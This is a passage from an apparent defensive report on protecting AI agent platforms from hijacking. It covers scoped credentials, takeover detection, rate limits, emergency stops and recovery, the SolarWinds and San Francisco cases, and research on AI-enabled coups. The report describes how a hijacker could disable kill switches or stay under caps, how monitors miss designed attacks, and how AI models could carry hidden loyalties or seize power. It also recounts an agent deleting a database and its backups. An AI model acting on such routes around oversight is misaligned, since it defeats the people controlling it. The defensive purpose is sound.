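The experiments suggest that an organisation should assume some false orders will get past its models, and limit what those orders can achieve. It can start by restricting each agent's credentials. When a refund agent begins work on a claim, the identity system might issue a token that lets it open one taxpayer's file and pay no more than the amount claimed, and that expires after ten minutes. A thief who copied the token could use it only on that claim until it expired, whereas a copied standing password would give access to every file until somebody changed it.

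In the personnel experiment, a token of this kind could have stopped the theft. Finding out which department somebody works in requires only the public table. If the token had covered only that table, the database would have refused to release the social security numbers, even though the user was allowed to see them.

Short-lived credentials help less when an attacker keeps control of the computer that uses them. Binance's attackers took over the engineers' computers on 20 October and used the deployment credentials on 29 October. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, but the attackers still controlled the computers and might have obtained a new one. To prevent this, the identity system could require something an intruder on the computer cannot supply, such as confirmation of each deployment with the engineer's separate security key.

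The load on the identity system is manageable. If the tax authority's 3,000 agents each handled 200 tasks a day, they would need 600,000 tokens a day, or about seven a second. But if the service that issues the tokens failed, every agent would stop within ten minutes. An overnight job would also need its token renewed repeatedly, and each renewal should include a check that nobody has cancelled the job.

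A larger burden comes from tasks that need more access than expected. Suppose 5% of 10,000 daily claims require a document that the original token does not cover, and a clerk spends three minutes on each request for wider access. That would take 25 hours of staff time a day. The authority could reduce this by issuing broader tokens for reading low-risk documents and keeping the narrow ones for private records, payments and changes. However, a hijacked agent could then read more than its task required.

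### Shrink permissions at every handover

An agent that passes on work should pass on only the permissions needed for that work, and never more than it has itself. Let R be the set of actions the original requester may take, T the set that the task needs, and A₁ to Aₙ the sets that the organisation allows to each agent in the chain. The last agent may then take only the actions that belong to every set:

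R ∩ T ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Each further handover adds another set to the formula, so a handover can remove permitted actions but never add any. An agent with few permissions gains nothing by passing a request to a more powerful agent, which can act on the request using only the permissions both agents have.

For example, a clerk at the tax authority is allowed to open 40,000 files and approve refunds of up to $2,000. She asks an orchestrator to settle one claim for $640. The orchestrator is allowed to open only that file and pay up to $640. It asks a second agent to check the claimant's bank details, and passes on only the permission to compare one account number with the bank's records. If an attacker uses a planted instruction to take over the second agent, that agent can give a false answer about one account, but it cannot open another file or pay anyone.

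The identity system has to calculate these limits itself. If the orchestrator's model decided how much to pass on, an attacker who deceived the model could get it to pass on too much. In the experiment with labels, orchestrators often chose the wrong agent for the job. They could still do so with enforced limits, but each mistake would put only one task at risk.

If the orchestrator settled 500 claims a day averaging $640, an attacker who controlled it could misdirect $320,000 a day without exceeding the limit on any claim. The payment system should therefore also limit the total that one orchestrator can pay in a day, or the number of new bank accounts it can pay into. On busy days, some honest claimants would then have to wait until the next day to be paid.

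Shrinking permissions also rules out some useful work. A manager may be entitled to know the average salary in her department but not individual salaries. An agent needs them to calculate the average, and under the formula it cannot read them for her. The organisation can provide a small, fixed program that reads the salaries and returns only the average. This program deliberately uses authority that the manager lacks, so its designers have to consider how people might misuse it. In a department of two, for instance, the manager could work out her colleague's salary from the average and her own. Each exception takes time to design, which makes the system less flexible than one where agents can read whatever they need.

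The formula limits orders passed down the chain, but an attacker's instructions can also travel back up in an agent's answer. In the personnel experiment, the database agent's answer carried the attacker's instruction to the orchestrator, which could command the email agent. One remedy is to restrict the form of answers. If the orchestrator asks for a department, the software between the agents can reject any answer that isn't on the organisation's list of departments. This works well for names, dates and amounts, but an agent that summarises complaints has to return free text. The orchestrator should have fewer permissions while it handles that text. For example, it might be allowed to write a report but not to have any agent send an email outside the organisation.

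### Check the original requester's rights at the final step

The system that carries out an action, such as the database or the payment system, should check who first requested it. Agents cannot be trusted to report this themselves, so the identity system should put the requester's name and the chain of agents into a signed token that the agents can pass on but not alter. The system carrying out the action should then allow it only if both the requester and the agent have permission for it.

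This solves the problem of the man who asked about his business partner. The tax authority would treat him as the requester, so the agent that answers letters could open only the files he was entitled to see. It could not open the partner's file even if the man persuaded it that he had a good reason.

The check fails when the system misidentifies the requester. ServiceNow's flaw let an outsider appear to be an administrator, so the final system would have found that the requester had full permission. The check also fails when the system identifies the requester correctly but the agent does something the requester did not ask for, as in the personnel experiment. It therefore works best together with a token limited to the task, because the token restricts the agent to what the user both asked for and is allowed to do.

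An agent that works unattended may have no requester. One that looks for suspicious claims overnight, for example, acts for the authority as a whole. The organisation can give such an agent a named owner and a fixed purpose, with permissions that serve only that purpose. If an outsider's letter or application triggers the agent, the outsider should count as the requester.

Treating outsiders this way complicates fraud detection, because an agent may need to compare the man's return with his partner's, which he has no right to see. The authority would need a separate agent that can read both files but cannot write to either man. It could warn the clerk that the returns do not match, and the clerk would decide what to tell the two men. This is slower than having one agent read the files and answer the letter, and it requires staff who can handle the warnings.

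This check can also be expensive to add to older systems. Many databases recognise only one shared login for an entire application, so they cannot identify who is making a request. Until the organisation replaces such a database, a program in front of it can check requests, but anyone who gets past that program will have access to everything in the database.

### Stop agents from widening their own powers

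The other limits offer little protection if an agent can change them. No agent should be able to edit its own permissions, instructions or spending limits, approve its own requests, or create another agent with more permissions than it has. In the ServiceNow demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator gained lasting access by using an agent that could create user accounts and give them administrator rights. If the agent had been unable to grant those rights, the outsider could still have misused an administrator's agents until ServiceNow fixed the flaw, but could not have used this agent to create a new administrator account.

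If two agents can edit each other's permissions, each can obtain anything the other can grant. The permission graph will show this as a route from an agent back to its own settings. The organisation should look for such routes whenever it adds an agent, including routes through the identity system and the system that distributes updates. Any agent that another creates should stop when its creator does, so that it cannot keep permissions its creator has lost.

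This rule prevents some of the most convenient uses of agents. For example, a help-desk agent could still reset ordinary employees' passwords, but administrators would have to ask a person to reset theirs. An agent that maintains software could propose changes to the system that controls it but not make them. An agent that lost access to a file at night would have to wait until somebody restored it.

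The organisation can shorten some of these delays by listing temporary permissions that the identity system may grant without anyone's approval. For example, a refund agent might get an hour's access to an archive of old returns, as long as the clerk it works for can also read it. The list should not include permissions that affect other agents, logins or payment limits. Changes to the list should need a second approval from a person, because an agent that could add an entry would again be setting its own limits.

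## Detect a takeover, stop it and regain control

Narrow permissions, signed instructions and second approvals can all fail at once, for example when two administrators belong to the same faction. The organisation's losses then depend on how soon somebody notices, how much the agents can do in the meantime, and whether anyone outside the platform can stop them.

### Why a takeover is hard to see

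Security software mostly looks for things that don't belong, such as malicious files or logins from unfamiliar countries. But after a takeover, the orders come from a genuine administrator account, so the log entry for a higher refund limit looks the same as if the head of the tax authority had requested it.

A hijacker who wants to keep control usually has to weaken the platform's safeguards, and those changes are easier to spot than the orders that follow. Such changes can also have innocent explanations, so somebody has to check them.

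| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New administrator, or a new login key for an existing one | A new employee or a lost key | Phone the person and their manager |
| Weaker approval rule, or a new approver | An urgent repair | Find the approved request and the date for restoring the rule |
| Reduced logging | Saving on storage | Ask the team that keeps the logs |
| One command that affects hundreds of agents | A planned release | Compare it with the release calendar |
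| New credentials or permissions for an application | A new connection to another product | Ask the application's owner |
| Changed trust settings, which decide whose logins the system accepts | A merger or a new supplier | Compare them with the last approved settings |

CISA wrote its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* for US government departments after a Russian espionage campaign. The guidance recommends looking for unusual credentials in applications, altered trust settings and login tokens that nobody can account for. It also recommends comparing what administrators do, and how often, with their normal activity, which it describes as often the only way to detect anomalous activity.

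Several signs together are stronger evidence of a takeover than one alone. Suppose the tax authority normally appoints an administrator once a month, changes an approval rule twice a month and adjusts its logging once a month. If these events were independent, all three would fall on the same day about once in 37 years, so routine changes would almost never trigger an alarm for that combination. In practice, false alarms would be more common because maintenance work can bunch the changes together. A patient hijacker could also avoid the alarm by spreading the changes over several weeks. The authority should therefore check every day that its current administrators, approval rules and logging settings match the last approved versions, however long ago each one changed.

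Software that monitors AI for malicious behaviour helps, but it can repeatedly miss the same attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which the AI developer Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. If each run had had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack, ten runs would have caught about 99.9% of them. The attacks were specially designed, so the monitoring may do better against ordinary misbehaviour, but running the same monitor more often would probably not catch the attacks it missed in all ten runs.

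### SolarWinds, a management tool compromised for months

SolarWinds Orion is software for monitoring networks and managing the devices on them. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service used it to get into US government departments and private companies. The main public account is *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for the US Congress.

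| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest known intrusion into SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | The intruder tests whether it can add code to Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | The intruder adds the malicious code |
| Late March to early June 2020 | SolarWinds unknowingly offers customers the altered updates |
| November 2020 | A security company finds the first evidence |
| 12 December 2020 | The security company FireEye notifies SolarWinds |
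| 13 December 2020 | CISA issues an emergency directive to federal agencies |
| 14 May 2021 | CISA publishes its guidance on evicting the intruder |

The exact dates of the code's insertion and FireEye's warning come from the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. It dates the first intrusion to around September 2019, based on a report by a New York regulator. SolarWinds later found evidence that the intruder had been inside its systems for at least nine months before the October test.

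After a customer installed the update, the malicious code stayed dormant for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the customer's systems and contacted the intruder's servers. According to GAO, the intruder sought long-term access through legitimate credentials, accounts and applications, and read data for several months before anyone saw signs of a breach.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update but the intruder compromised fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, where the code could not contact the intruder. Of the rest, the intruder pursued only a few. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure and based its estimate partly on a sample of internet address records, but it said US government estimates were consistent with its own. The victims included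 nine federal agencies.

The most important missing safeguard was a check of the finished software against its source code. The intruder added the malicious code while SolarWinds' automated system was building the product, without changing the source code. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results.

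The intruder's main purpose was espionage, although GAO noted that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The case is good evidence that access through management software can stay hidden for months, but a hijacker who gave orders would probably leave more traces than one who only read files.

### Keep logs and alarms away from the administrators

An administrator who can delete log entries can hide a takeover. The platform should therefore send a copy of every command to a separate store within seconds. The store should accept new records but prevent anyone from changing or deleting them until a fixed period has passed. People other than the platform's administrators should run the store, with logins from a different identity system, because anyone who can reset a log keeper's password can get into the logs.

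A hijacker might also switch off logging on the platform, so the log store should raise an alarm when records stop arriving. The systems in which agents act should keep their own logs, so that investigators can compare them with the platform's. If the payment system recorded 900 refunds and the platform's log shows 700, either someone has tampered with a log or 200 refunds came through another route.

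Alarms should go to people outside the administrators' team, by a route that doesn't depend on the organisation's ordinary email. The SolarWinds intruder had access to some employees' email accounts and could have read a warning sent there.

The organisation also has to keep its logs long enough to show how an attack began. Nearly two years passed between the first known intrusion at SolarWinds and its discovery, so a company that deleted logs after 90 days would have lost that record. GAO found that some agencies had preserved their data less well than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

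Storing the logs need not be a serious obstacle. If the tax authority's 3,000 agents each handled 200 tasks a day, and each task produced ten records of one kilobyte, two years of logs would take up about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. Privacy is a harder problem, because complete logs would contain taxpayers' details. The authority could keep the commands and settings for years but delete the contents of letters and tax returns much sooner.

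### What a rate limit buys

A rate limit caps how many changes the agents can make in a given time. If *n* agents each make *r* changes an hour, the system has a cap of *c* changes an hour, and *t* hours pass before somebody stops them, the number of changes is at most:

min(*n* × *r*, *c*) × *t*

A thousand agents making one change a minute would make 240,000 changes in four hours. A cap of 500 changes an hour across the whole system would allow only 2,000. Without the cap, the agents would make 2,000 changes in two minutes, so the cap gives defenders four hours to respond before the damage reaches that level. It also makes repair possible. If a clerk needed five minutes to check and reverse each change, 2,000 changes would take 167 hours of work and 240,000 would take 20,000 hours.

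The cap has to apply to the whole system. With a limit of five changes an hour for each agent, a thousand agents could still make 5,000 an hour, and a hijacker could raise the total by creating more agents. The payment system or database that the agents are changing should also enforce the cap. If the platform enforced it, whoever captured the platform could raise it.

Counting commands isn't enough when one command can do enormous damage. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts a story told by ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, about an AI agent with excessive permissions that deleted a company's entire production database and every backup. No attacker was involved, and nobody could have responded in nine seconds. A useful safeguard would limit how many records a command can affect, or how much money it can move, without a person's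 approval.

Rate limits also slow legitimate work. If the tax authority normally makes 300 changes an hour but needs 5,000 before a filing deadline, it must raise the cap for those days, and a hijacker could wait until then to act. The increase should require a second approval and end automatically. A hidden hijacker can also stay below the cap. At 500 changes an hour, day and night, the hijacker would make 360,000 changes in 30 days, more than the uncapped agents would make in four hours, so the cap helps only if somebody eventually notices the takeover.

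### Freeze the administrators, revoke credentials or halt the agents

Once an alarm looks serious, the defenders can stop administrators from changing anything, cancel the agents' credentials, or shut the agents down.

| Response | What it stops | What may continue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the administrators | New orders, new accounts and changes to rules | Agents following orders they already have | Lawful administrators cannot make repairs |
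| Revoke the agents' credentials | Access to files, payments and other tools | Tokens issued earlier, unless someone cancels them too | Work stops wherever agents need those credentials |
| Halt the agents | The agents' work, including harmful tasks | Permissions that agents have already given to others | All useful work stops, some of it half finished |

Freezing the administrators is usually the best first response because a false alarm does little harm. If the tax authority froze its administrators for two hours by mistake, a few changes to settings would be delayed, whereas halting all 3,000 agents for the same time would delay about 50,000 tasks. An automatic alarm can therefore trigger a freeze on fairly weak evidence, but a full halt should need stronger evidence and a human decision. If money is already leaving, the defenders should revoke the payment agents' credentials without waiting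 to see whether the freeze works.

To revoke an agent's credentials in Okta's product, an administrator must separately disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. When Okta described the procedure, it offered no automatic trigger and advised customers who needed a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a stop that can block a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The stop recognises each agent by an identifier in its tokens, and MuleSoft instructs customers in its documentation to have their identity system put the identifier there. A hijacker who controlled the identity system might be able to give a hijacked agent another agent's identifier, so that the stop blocked the wrong agent.

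Halting the agents doesn't undo what they have already set up. In the Binance theft, money could keep leaving after the company halted ordinary withdrawals, because the attackers' program still had its own permission. A halt can also destroy evidence in the agents' working memory, so defenders should copy that memory first if it is safe to delay.

### The emergency stop as a target

At its conference in May 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated an emergency stop for AI agents. According to Lichtenberg, a simulated attacker had told a pricing agent to set shipping charges to $1 and not to log the change. An executive pressed one button, and the system revoked the agent's permissions, traced what it had done and opened a security incident. The AI Economy (2026), a technology newsletter, adds that the stop cut off the agent's access to models and tools through ServiceNow's gateway, and that customers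 can let the platform act automatically or leave the decision to a person.

McDermott said customers would be able to stop any agent in the enterprise with a single action. Techzine, a technology news site, called the plan ambitious and technically very challenging. The finished feature covers a narrower range of agents, and ServiceNow's release notes do not list Microsoft's among them.

The stop wasn't ready when ServiceNow showed it, and the company expected to make it generally available in August (ServiceNow, 2026). In the meantime, ServiceNow suggested other ways to stop an agent in a post on its community site. Users could cancel a running task themselves, but most of the other methods required an administrator of the same platform. Those methods would help with a faulty agent, but during a takeover the hijacker might have removed the lawful administrators or might be one of them.

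A hijacker with control of an emergency stop could use it to halt the agents that detect fraud. The hijacker could also restart agents that the defenders had stopped, because ServiceNow's feature can reinstate agents too, or threaten to halt everything unless the organisation met their demands. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower roles* (2026) gives the role of AI steward extensive permissions to configure and manage the control tower. A customer should find out whether people in this role can also use the emergency stop, change its settings or switch it off.

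*Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes another ServiceNow tool whose settings make it easy to disable a stop. The tool detects agents started repeatedly on the same record, mainly to prevent wasted spending. It checks once a day. By default, it looks for at least 25 records that have each triggered the same agent more than a set number of times in a day, and it only sends warnings. A customer can set it to disable the agent's trigger after three consecutive days, or turn detection off altogether. In three days, a thousand agents each making one change a minute would make 4.32 million changes, and the tool would never detect a hijacker whose agents touched each record only once. It may work well for controlling costs, but its name could lead a customer to expect protection from a takeover.

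An independent stop has to work even when a hostile group controls both the platform and its identity system. It therefore needs its own logins, and it should act on systems that the agents depend on, such as the network connection to the payment system. The people who operate it should not be platform administrators or report to the same manager as them. It should be able to stop agents but not command or restart them, so that someone who captured it could cause disruption but not take over the agents' work.

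The organisation also has to decide how many people must agree to use the stop. Suppose five people hold it, each with a 2% yearly chance of having their login captured and a 70% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. If these events are independent, the choice looks like this:

| People needed to trigger the stop | Yearly chance that attackers capture enough logins | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
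|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.4% | 3.1% |

Requiring two people to stop the agents makes misuse much less likely but leaves a small chance that nobody can stop them in time. The tax authority could let one person cut off a small group of payment agents and require two people for a complete halt.

To protect the stop from being disabled, the organisation can make the agents depend on continued permission. A separate service could renew their right to use the payment system every ten minutes. If a hijacker disabled that service, the agents would lose their access. Any fault in the service would also stop the agents, so the organisation would need a spare that was equally independent of the platform. It should test the stop regularly by triggering it on a few real agents and checking that the payment system refuses their requests. A message on the platform's screen that the agents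 have stopped isn't proof, because a hijacker could fake it.

### The order of recovery

After SolarWinds, the US government separated the immediate response from the full recovery. According to CISA's page on the attack, its emergency directive required agencies to disconnect or switch off Orion immediately. The eviction guidance, which followed five months later, divides the work into preparing and investigating, removing the intruder, and confirming the removal succeeded. It instructs agencies to complete the removal steps fully and in the order given.

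The order matters because, according to CISA, the intruder got past multi-factor logins and moved into Microsoft's cloud by compromising the systems that let one service accept another's logins. If agencies had replaced their passwords while the intruder still controlled those systems, the intruder could have stolen the new ones too. Under the guidance, agencies first disconnect from the internet, then reset the account whose key protects login tickets across an office's Microsoft network. They must reset it twice because the system also keeps the previous key. Later, they rebuild computers and replace the remaining passwords.

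The same reasoning gives an order for an AI management platform.

| Step | What to do | What could go wrong if a later step came first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity system | Remove unknown administrators, login keys and trust settings | The hijacker could create a new administrator on the repaired platform |
| 2. Platform | Restore its roles, approval rules and logging, or rebuild it | The platform could pass the agents' new credentials to the hijacker |
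| 3. Credentials | Issue new ones and cancel every old token | The hijacker could use an old credential to alter the restored instructions |
| 4. Instructions and software | Restore versions signed before the takeover and check them | The agents could resume work on the hijacker's orders |
| 5. Agents | Restart them in small groups, those that only read first | |

Defenders may have to revoke the agents' credentials within minutes to stop a theft, but they should wait to issue new ones until they have secured the identity system and the platform. The agents will be idle until then.

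To choose a clean copy of the instructions, the organisation needs to know when the takeover began, because any backup made after that date may contain the hijacker's changes. If the date is uncertain, staff should compare old versions with the records of what reviewers approved, and rewrite any instructions they can't verify.

Recovery is slow and disruptive even when it goes well. CISA warned leaders that evicting the SolarWinds intruder would require disconnecting their networks from the internet for several days. Under its guidance, computers stay off the network until staff have fully cleaned them, and senior leaders receive a report on the remaining risk before they decide whether to reconnect. Staff then tighten controls on administrators' accounts over 60 days. Stryker, whose attackers wiped its devices openly, took 29 days to become fully operational. GAO warned that the SolarWinds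 intruder might still have undiscovered access even after the agencies' work had given CISA some confidence that it was gone.

### San Francisco's locked network

*P. v. Childs* (California Court of Appeal, 2013) describes how the city of San Francisco lost administrative control of its computer network for twelve days in July 2008 because its principal network engineer, Terry Childs, would not give up the passwords. Childs had built the fibre-optic network, FiberWAN, which connected more than 65 city departments. From spring 2007 he was the only person who could administer it.

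He had changed the passwords and removed the backup settings from a server that other engineers could use. He disabled password recovery on the departments' devices. On the central devices, he kept the settings only in memory that was wiped when the power went off, so an attempt to reset a password would erase them. He also installed modems that let him enter the network without leaving a record.

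Many of these changes were signs of a takeover, and Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, knew about the most important one for more than a year. In May 2007, a department had a problem while Childs was away, and Tong learned that the only other engineer on the project had no access. He decided not to confront Childs, partly because he feared it would slow the work, and he believed that password recovery would let a new administrator in if necessary. By February 2008, Childs was refusing direct instructions to share the passwords. He told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later described as a joke about his skill.

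On 9 July managers told Childs they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave passwords that didn't work. The previous day he had disabled the ports that let engineers connect directly to the central devices, and that morning he had restricted administration to a single computer. City staff and outside experts could not get in.

Nobody lost service, because the network kept running on its existing settings. But the city could not repair or change the network, and it postponed connecting two departments. It also had to call off a planned power cut at its data centre on 19 July, because losing power could have wiped the settings. The police arrested Childs on 12 July. Nine days later, he gave the passwords and backup settings to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer.

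Childs argued that he was protecting the network from managers who weren't competent to run it. He had some support on narrower points. Three experts testified that it was unwise to reveal a password over a speakerphone, as the managers had asked him to do, and a defence expert said that managers generally don't need such access. The prosecution answered that Childs had not mentioned security when he refused to give the password. A jury convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user, and the appeal court upheld his four-year sentence and an order to pay the city almost $1.5 million.

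The city had formal authority throughout but could not use it until Childs cooperated. A second administrator and a backup outside his control would probably have ended the dispute on the first day. An organisation in a similar position should get working access and test it before telling the administrator about a reassignment. Otherwise, it might have to rely on persuasion or the courts, which could take much longer with a determined faction than with one man in jail.

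A delay could also do more harm on an AI management platform. FiberWAN only carried other people's traffic, whereas agents following a hijacker's instructions would make new payments and decisions every day. A company that rents its platform may be able to ask the supplier to reset the administrator accounts, an option San Francisco did not have. The company should agree with the supplier in advance how to verify such a request, because a hijacker could make one too.

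Within days of regaining access, San Francisco gave several engineers administrative rights and put a copy of the settings back on a shared server. The recovery work continued until late November, and its costs included $646,000 for outside consultants and $220,000 in staff time.

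## Judge how much state or company power would change hands

A faction that hijacks an AI management platform may control the agents without gaining the power of the organisation they work for. In 2008 one engineer was able to shut San Francisco out of its own computer network, but that did not enable him to run the city. Similarly, a faction that commanded every agent in a tax authority might still collect no tax if banks rejected the authority's payment files and taxpayers ignored its letters. To judge how much power would change hands, a defender has to consider everyone whose cooperation the agents' work depends on, as well as the platform itself.

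### Disruption, temporary use and rule

A takeover can result in disruption, temporary use or rule. Disruption means the faction stops the agents or makes their work worthless. Temporary use means the faction gets the agents to do something for it, such as pay out money, before somebody stops them. Rule means the faction keeps governing through the agents, and other people treat its orders as the institution's own. The table compares what each result would require at the tax authority.

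| Question | Disruption | Temporary use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long must control last? | Minutes | Hours or weeks | Months or years |
| What must the agents do without people? | Nothing, because they only have to stop | One task, such as paying false refunds | Most of the authority's work, including unusual cases and repairs |
| Who else must cooperate? | Nobody | Banks, until the money has moved | Staff, banks, suppliers and most taxpayers |
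| Must courts and others accept the new commander? | No | No, as long as they don't notice | Yes, unless they are unable to resist |

The attack on Stryker caused disruption, and the Binance theft involved temporary use lasting almost four hours. Both did great damage, but neither gave the attackers lasting authority over the company.

Ruling is harder because the faction needs several kinds of support at once, and losing any of them can end its rule. Suppose the tax authority's lawful leaders could get the bank to reject the authority's payment files within one day, the cloud supplier to suspend its account within three days, and a court to order its staff within eight days to stop cooperating with the faction. The faction could then rule for at most one day, or at most three if it won over the bank. To stay in power, it would have to win over, coerce or replace all three.

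These times can be much longer in practice, because a bank that rejects the authority's files also stops legitimate refunds, and its managers may not know which side is lawful. A defender should therefore ask each outside organisation in advance what proof it would need to cut off the authority, and how long it would take to act.

### How AI could replace the helpers a coup needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make most of a would-be ruler's supporters unnecessary. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. Any of these people can refuse an order or warn others, so a would-be ruler has to keep enough of them on side. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might take power and keep it.

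If a coup needs the help of ten groups and each has an independent 80% chance of going along, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If obedient AI agents replaced seven of the groups, the chance that the other three all go along would be 0.8³, or 51%. These numbers are only illustrative, but replacing any group that might refuse makes the coup more likely to succeed.

The report identifies three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the designers might not settle what the robots should do when his orders break the law. The second is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion,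 hacking or designing weapons.

The three factors reinforce each other. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him could order them to build hidden loyalties into later models, and exclusive access to the best AI would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. According to the April 2025 report, all three factors depended on AI much more capable than any that existed then. Open and hidden loyalties also require governments or armies to use such AI widely.

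In this argument, hijacking is one of four ways to stage a coup with military AI, along with a command structure that gives one person too much power, hidden loyalties, and a secret build-up of new weapons. A group with far better hacking tools than its opponents could break into many autonomous weapons at once, disable some and command the rest. The group might not need to command most of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

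Forethought argues that breaking into so many systems at once is more plausible than it may seem, because the weapons may share the same flaws, especially if AI from one developer designed most of them in a hurry. A shared management platform would make this easier still, because hijackers who captured it could command many weapons without breaking into each one.

However, most of the danger the report describes comes from people who already hold high office, such as heads of state, generals and the executives of AI companies. Phishing-resistant logins would not stop a president from using his own login to give an illegal order. Today soldiers and officials may refuse such an order, and an institution that replaces them with obedient agents loses that protection even if nobody hijacks its platform.

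### Hidden loyalties

Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI developer the person most likely to create a hidden loyalty, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also do it. In its main scenario, the executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI agents that obey only him. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to their successors. Eventually governments and armies use the models, and he can give the models an order whenever he chooses.

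Each step removes people who might have noticed. An army might test too late, because the models that design its weapons could already be loyal to the executive and working to pass the tests.

The evidence for this is partial. By 2025, researchers had shown that they could train a model to hide its aims until it had a chance to act on them. But the report describes such deception as basic and easy to discover at that time, and says it would have been very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. It says this will probably become easier as AI takes over AI development, but that ways of detecting hidden loyalties will probably improve too, so success is not certain.

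A hidden loyalty in a model would survive the usual recovery from a hijacking. Defenders could remove the hijackers' accounts, issue new credentials and restore the approved instructions, and the model would still secretly serve someone else. To look for a hidden loyalty, auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data, and preferably to the training code and a record of every change to it. An organisation that rents a model rarely has any of these. Using several suppliers would, however, limit how many of its agents shared one loyalty.

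### Hacking models and smaller groups

Advances in AI hacking during 2026 suggested that a coup might need fewer people well before AI could replace an army. That year Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. With such a model, a faction would need fewer skilled hackers, so fewer people might betray it. It might, for example, disable official communications during a disputed election and use the confusion to install its own candidate, without having to overpower the state.

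Anthropic gave companies that maintain important software early access to its Mythos model so they could repair their systems first. This gives defenders a head start, but only until other developers have similar models. It also lets a private company decide which organisations get to protect themselves early.

This argument is convincing if the attackers only want to disrupt systems or use them temporarily. Even before Mythos, CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's assistant in just two hours with $20 worth of AI. The argument is weaker if they want to rule, because a hacking model can break into a government's systems but can't make judges, banks or soldiers accept whoever controls those systems.

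### Why control might not last

The owners of a data centre can cut off its electricity, and a cloud supplier can close an account. Either step would end a faction's command of the agents that run there, even if the faction still had the logins. But the faction may control the building, or the owners may be on its side. Shutting down the agents also stops the work they do. A tax authority could manage without its agents for a month if it had kept enough staff to pay urgent refunds by hand, but if it had dismissed those staff, it might give in to the hijackers instead.

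Other institutions also have their own systems. Someone who hijacked the tax authority's platform would not control the central bank, the courts or the army, and each could use its own systems to oppose the new commander. This protection is weaker where many institutions share one platform or one supplier's model. Davidson and his co-authors likewise think coups are much more likely if one AI developer is far ahead of all the others.

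Another obstacle for coup plotters is convincing people that the coup will succeed. Davidson makes this point in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. According to Singh, most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that senior generals support them because the claim can become true if nobody contradicts it.

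This can win over even people who dislike the coup. Suppose an officer would lose 10 points by ending up on the defeated side and 2 points by betraying a government he prefers. If the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, he can expect to lose 10*p* points by staying loyal and 10(1 − *p*) + 2 points by joining. Joining loses him fewer points when *p* is above 0.6, so he will join a coup he opposes if he thinks its chance of success is better than 60%.

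This can let a minority win. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army might be enough if it stormed the main buildings and silenced key commanders, because the soldiers who opposed it would not know how many others agreed with them. It also means the ten groups of helpers in the earlier calculation would not decide independently. If they all copied each other, the chance that all ten went along could be as high as 80% without any help from AI.

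Singh's theory implies that commanding the AI agents will not be enough for a faction if generals, judges and ministers publicly deny that it is in charge. It also implies that a faction could use captured agents to create the impression that it has already won. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser used throughout the army, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Senior officials therefore need a way to reach each other that does not pass through the agents or the platform that manages them.

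Unlike soldiers, agents need not wait to see who is winning, which could help a faction even if it controlled only a few of them. Davidson suggested that 10% of an automated army might be enough to seize power if the other 90% had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Telling agents to stop when authority is in doubt favours whichever side still has agents, or people, that act.

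A group that seizes power must also be able to keep it. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one after widespread discontent, because it could not run the country without the rest of society. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by doing the work of people who refuse to cooperate. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of a country's work can continue without willing people. Agents that can assess taxes and write letters would replace some officials, but not the police officers, electricians and lorry drivers a government also depends on.

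However, AI powerful enough to replace everyone might not stay obedient, and a system that seized a country for somebody might keep control itself. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a coup using AI with hidden aims of its own could succeed at first, until the AI took power from the plotters. This gives careful plotters a reason to hold back, but it does not protect anyone from reckless or overconfident ones. Hijackers would run a particular risk because they would rely on models that somebody else had trained and that they had little chance to examine.

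### Yemen's internet provider under the Houthis

Yemen's civil war is a test case for how long a faction can keep an administrative system it has captured. In September 2014 the Houthis, an armed rebel group, took the capital, Sana'a, and gained control of YemenNet, the country's main internet provider. Recorded Future's *Underlying Dimensions of Yemen's Civil War* found that they had kept control of it since then, along with the censorship tools its previous controllers had used.

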